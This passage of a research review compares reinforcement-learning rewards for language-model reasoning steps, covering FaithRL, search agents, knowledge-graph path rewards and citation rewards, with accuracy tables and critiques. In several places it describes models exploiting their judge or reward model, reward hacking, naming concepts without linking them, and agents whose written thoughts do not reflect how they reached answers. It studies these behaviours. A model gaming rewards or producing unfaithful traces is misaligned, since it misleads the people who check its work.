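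FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. Under the usual reward of 1 or 0, a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" both get 0. FaithRL gives y₀ for a right answer, 0 for a needless "I don't know" and −x₀ for a wrong answer, where x₀ is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training and y₀ is the share it answered incorrectly. Qwen started at 59.2% correct and 16.3% incorrect on MuSiQue, so with those figures a right answer would get 0.163 and a wrong one −0.592. On an answerable question, attempting an answer would then have a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model had more than a 78% chance of being right.

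### Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones

Gui and colleagues tested the models on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They made some questions in the last two unanswerable by removing documents. The table shows averages across the three test sets. It includes TruthRL, an answer-only method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a needless refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

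| Model | Training | Right, all questions | Right, answerable | Right, unanswerable | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 67.8% | 49.3% | 86.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | GRPO, answer only | 82.8% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen | TruthRL | 82.2% | 73.3% | 91.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen | FaithRL | 82.4% | 70.7% | 94.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama | None | 62.3% | 56.2% | 68.4% | 30.4% |
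| Llama | GRPO, answer only | 80.7% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama | TruthRL | 81.2% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama | FaithRL | 84.3% | 77.0% | 91.7% | 9.8% |

On answerable questions, plain GRPO produced more correct answers than FaithRL for both models on all three test sets. FaithRL was better at recognizing when evidence was missing. TruthRL achieved part of this improvement without checking any steps, so some of it probably comes from penalizing wrong answers.

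The researchers also tested the two changes separately with Qwen. Adding the step credit to plain GRPO lowered the share of right responses from 82.8% to 77.8%. Adding it to FaithRL's answer reward raised the share from 79.8% to 82.4% and cut wrong answers from 8.8% to 7.3%. As the researchers strengthened the step credit in four stages, the share of right responses went from 79.8% to 79.5%, 80.4%, 81.1% and 82.4%. This fairly steady rise makes chance a less likely explanation. The step credit seems to help answers only when combined with a suitable answer reward.

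Two other, earlier methods that reward factual accuracy in intermediate text, FSPO and KnowRL, gave fewer correct responses than plain GRPO with both models. Gui and colleagues argue that such methods allow chains of true but irrelevant statements.

### Did the steps improve?

During FaithRL training, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence backed rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It didn't rise meaningfully with GRPO or TruthRL. Kabra and colleagues measured whether a trace contains the intermediate answers, so their seemingly conflicting result may be compatible with this one. For example, a trace with three required facts and four irrelevant sentences contains every intermediate answer, but the evidence backs only 43% of its steps. Gui and colleagues observe that the GRPO model often wrote more than twice as many steps as the FaithRL model. Answer-only training could therefore have made the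 required names appear more often without raising the share of backed steps.

The 82.5% may be inflated because the Llama judge also supplied the training signal, and Qwen may have learned to write sentences this judge accepts. The mathematics tests are somewhat more independent, since neither model was trained on mathematics here. On GSM8K, where the judge compared steps with the reference solutions, 79.5% of the steps leading to FaithRL's correct answers passed, compared with 72.7% for GRPO. FaithRL also solved more of the problems, 86.9% against 72.3%. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so FaithRL may only have preserved a skill that GRPO damaged.

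Another set of counts is harder to reconcile with an improvement in the traces. To test the assumptions behind their theory, Gui and colleagues had the judge examine traces for 39,876 MuSiQue questions before and after FaithRL training. The share of traces that used all the required evidence rose from 26% to 39%, but the share that passed a strict check of every step fell from 36% to 26%. The researchers don't discuss this fall, and the strict check may differ from the one used in training. Still, a higher share of good steps doesn't guarantee more traces in which every step is good.

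### Search agents that ignore what they read

A search agent has to find its own documents. It writes a thought, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied such agents in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which shares its short title with the mathematics paper mentioned earlier. They measured three links in the process:

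- whether each query follows from the thought before it
- whether each thought makes proper use of the text just retrieved
- whether the last thought supports the final answer

A language model judged the first two measures. For the third, the researchers mainly used a string search to check whether the answer appears in the last thought. They call all three faithfulness, but none tests what caused the answer.

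Most of the agents' queries followed from their thoughts, but the other two links were often weak. The table shows results on HotpotQA for agents trained with outcome rewards:

| Agent | Exactly right answers | Thoughts that use the retrieved text | Answers that appear in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
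| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The two versions of Search-R1 are almost equally accurate, but the one with a format reward rarely discusses what it has read. In one case, it wrote only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered Wilhelm Röntgen. It may have taken the name from the documents, but its written steps don't show how it reached the answer. The study gives no scores for the agents before training, so it shows that good answers can come with poor steps but not that answer-only training made the steps worse.

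The researchers then added the second link to Search-R1's reward. Judging every thought with a large model would have been too slow, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one of the authors on 91 of 100 examples. An exactly right answer earned 1 point and good use of the retrieved text added at most 0.05. These are averages over seven test sets:

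| Reward | Exactly right answers | Thoughts that use the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Answer and thoughts, with the thought reward phased in after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| Answer and thoughts from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

The gain in answer accuracy is small, although three repeat runs of the phased-in version all scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The gain in thoughts varied by dataset, from 17 points on Natural Questions, which mostly needs a single look-up, to 5 points on MuSiQue and less than 1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

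The researchers prefer the phased-in version and attribute the lower accuracy of rewarding thoughts from the start to reward hacking. But rewarding thoughts from the start looks better for someone who cares mainly about the steps, because it matched the accuracy of answer-only training and had the highest score for thoughts. However, the reward model also produced the scores for thoughts, so they could partly reflect exploitation of that model. The string search provides some independent evidence, since the answer appeared in the last thought 86.9% of the time in the phased-in version, up from 80.8%, although the reward didn't require this.

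### Rewards from a known path

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "metoclopramide treats gastroparesis". When a question is built from a chain of triples, those triples are the correct steps for answering it. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used such chains to train Qwen3 models on multiple-choice medical questions. The questions came without documents, so the models had to recall the facts.

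The path reward is close to a containment rate turned into a training signal. It measures what share of the words naming the path's concepts appear in the trace:

path reward = 1.2 × share of words found + 0.3 if at least two are found

A penalty for repetition reduces this. A right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. A trace that includes every concept but gives the wrong answer therefore scores 0.5, while a trace that includes none of them but gives the right answer scores only 0.1.

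After SFT on worked solutions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
| Answer only | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path and answer, with wrong answers penalized | 82.2% |
| Path and answer, without the penalty | 68.0% |

Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward and the penalty work well together. But they sampled only two attempts per question, so GRPO with standard normalization gives the better attempt +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how far apart their scores are. The two combined rewards would rank a pair differently only when the wrong attempt's path reward is between 1.0 and 1.1 points higher than the right attempt's, which should be rare. Such rare differences are unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. Unstable training is a better explanation, and it could also account for the 2.7-point lead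 over answer-only reward. Without the initial SFT, answer-only reward did better at all three training set sizes.

The study measured only answers, and a correct answer can follow a false step. One printed trace from the final 14-billion-parameter model contains the false claim that a 17-year-old patient is "not yet of childbearing age", but the model then picks the correct option, the need for contraception.

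Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, give the path reward only when the answer is right, so naming the right concepts can't make up for a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, they "repair" the model with extra SFT on single facts it still gets wrong. Reinforcement learning on one- and two-hop questions then raised accuracy on three- to five-hop questions by 1.3 to 3.3 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.2 points without the repair. This supports Barzilai and colleagues' point that the starting model matters. But the main experiments have no version that rewards only the answer, and they measure only answers, so they don't show what the path reward contributed.

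### Rewarding searches and citations

*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for the documents it finds as well as for its final answer. The reward is the average of an answer score, which is 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the share of the required documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that finds every required document but answers wrongly earns 0.5.

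The answer-only baseline was Search-R1, with the same Qwen model and MuSiQue training questions. The new reward raised exact answers on MuSiQue from 25.4% to 31.7%, and the share of required documents found from 53.8% to 60.5%. Adding synthetic questions raised these to 34.5% and 61.9%. Exact answers rose more on the other test sets. On CofCA, they went from 18.4% to 35.8% with the new reward, and to 45.5% with the synthetic questions added. But Goel and colleagues also changed the training algorithm to prevent the collapses that affected Search-R1, so part of the first gain may come from that change instead of the reward. They did not measure whether the agent's written reasoning was correct.

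*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, which trains a model to answer from documents already in the prompt. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and answers. The reward covers the format, the cited documents and the answer, and a judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes only claims those documents support, and supports the answer.

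On MuSiQue, CRAFT training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of exact answers from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its traces that the judge rated consistent from 58.5% to 83.9%. SFT lowered both figures. The same judge's audit supplies both the training reward and the reported consistency score, so the consistency figure could be inflated. CRAFT's answer-only variant writes no reasoning, so it can serve as a baseline only for answers.

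### When step labels cost almost nothing

The usual argument for answer-only reward, that checking an answer takes much less work than labeling steps, is much weaker here. A knowledge graph already contains the path, and matching words against it takes almost no computing. PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ could supply intermediate answers just as easily. People did much of the work behind MuSiQue's sub-questions, but anyone who trains on the dataset now can use them without repeating that work. Even with a large model checking each sentence, FaithRL used only 14% more GPU time than GRPO, partly because the same model was already processing the documents to check the answer.

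For such tasks, the choice depends on which reward trains the model better for the intended aim. The FaithRL results favor plain GRPO for answering as many answerable questions as possible. The results from both FaithRL and the Amazon study favor rewarding steps for producing a trace that people can check against the documents, although in each case the main evidence comes from the judge used in training.

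Even with free labels, a model can exploit the knowledge-graph reward by mentioning the right concepts without connecting them. Step labels are still costly for ordinary questions about, say, a company's files, where no one has written down the path to the answer. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on datasets with these paths annotated.

### When there is more than one valid path

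Checking steps against a stored path can also penalize good reasoning. FaithRL assumes that each question has a single set of required facts. In the birdwatching example, that set would include "The son of Tom is Leo". A model could instead write that Tom's wife is Anna and that the son of Tom and Anna is Leo. This reasoning is equally sound, but a strict judge would reject the sentence about Tom's wife because that fact isn't in the set. The sentence would get no reward if the answer was right, and the full penalty if the model then gave a wrong name. Over time, training would favor the stored path.

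The word-matching reward has a similar problem with the unnamed route in the opera example, which is sound but never mentions Ida Holm. Useful checks can also lose credit because they aren't among the facts the answer requires. For example, the sentence "Nils Berg composed *The Salt Mill*, not *The Salt Road*" isn't a required fact, but it helps rule out a wrong candidate.

How much this matters depends on the data. MuSiQue was filtered to remove many shortcuts, so most of its questions may have only one practical route to the answer, while a question about a dense family tree or medical graph can have many.

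CRAFT avoids part of the problem by checking whether the reasoning follows the model's own plan and whether the documents support it, without requiring a particular trace. But it still rewards citing a fixed set of documents. Accepting every statement that the documents support would be more lenient, but would also reward irrelevant facts. For fictional families, a program could do better by finding every chain of facts that leads to the answer and crediting a step that belongs to any of them. It would accept the route through Tom's wife and still reject facts about unrelated people. That search should take little compute in a world of 25 people, like those Kabra and colleagues used for training.
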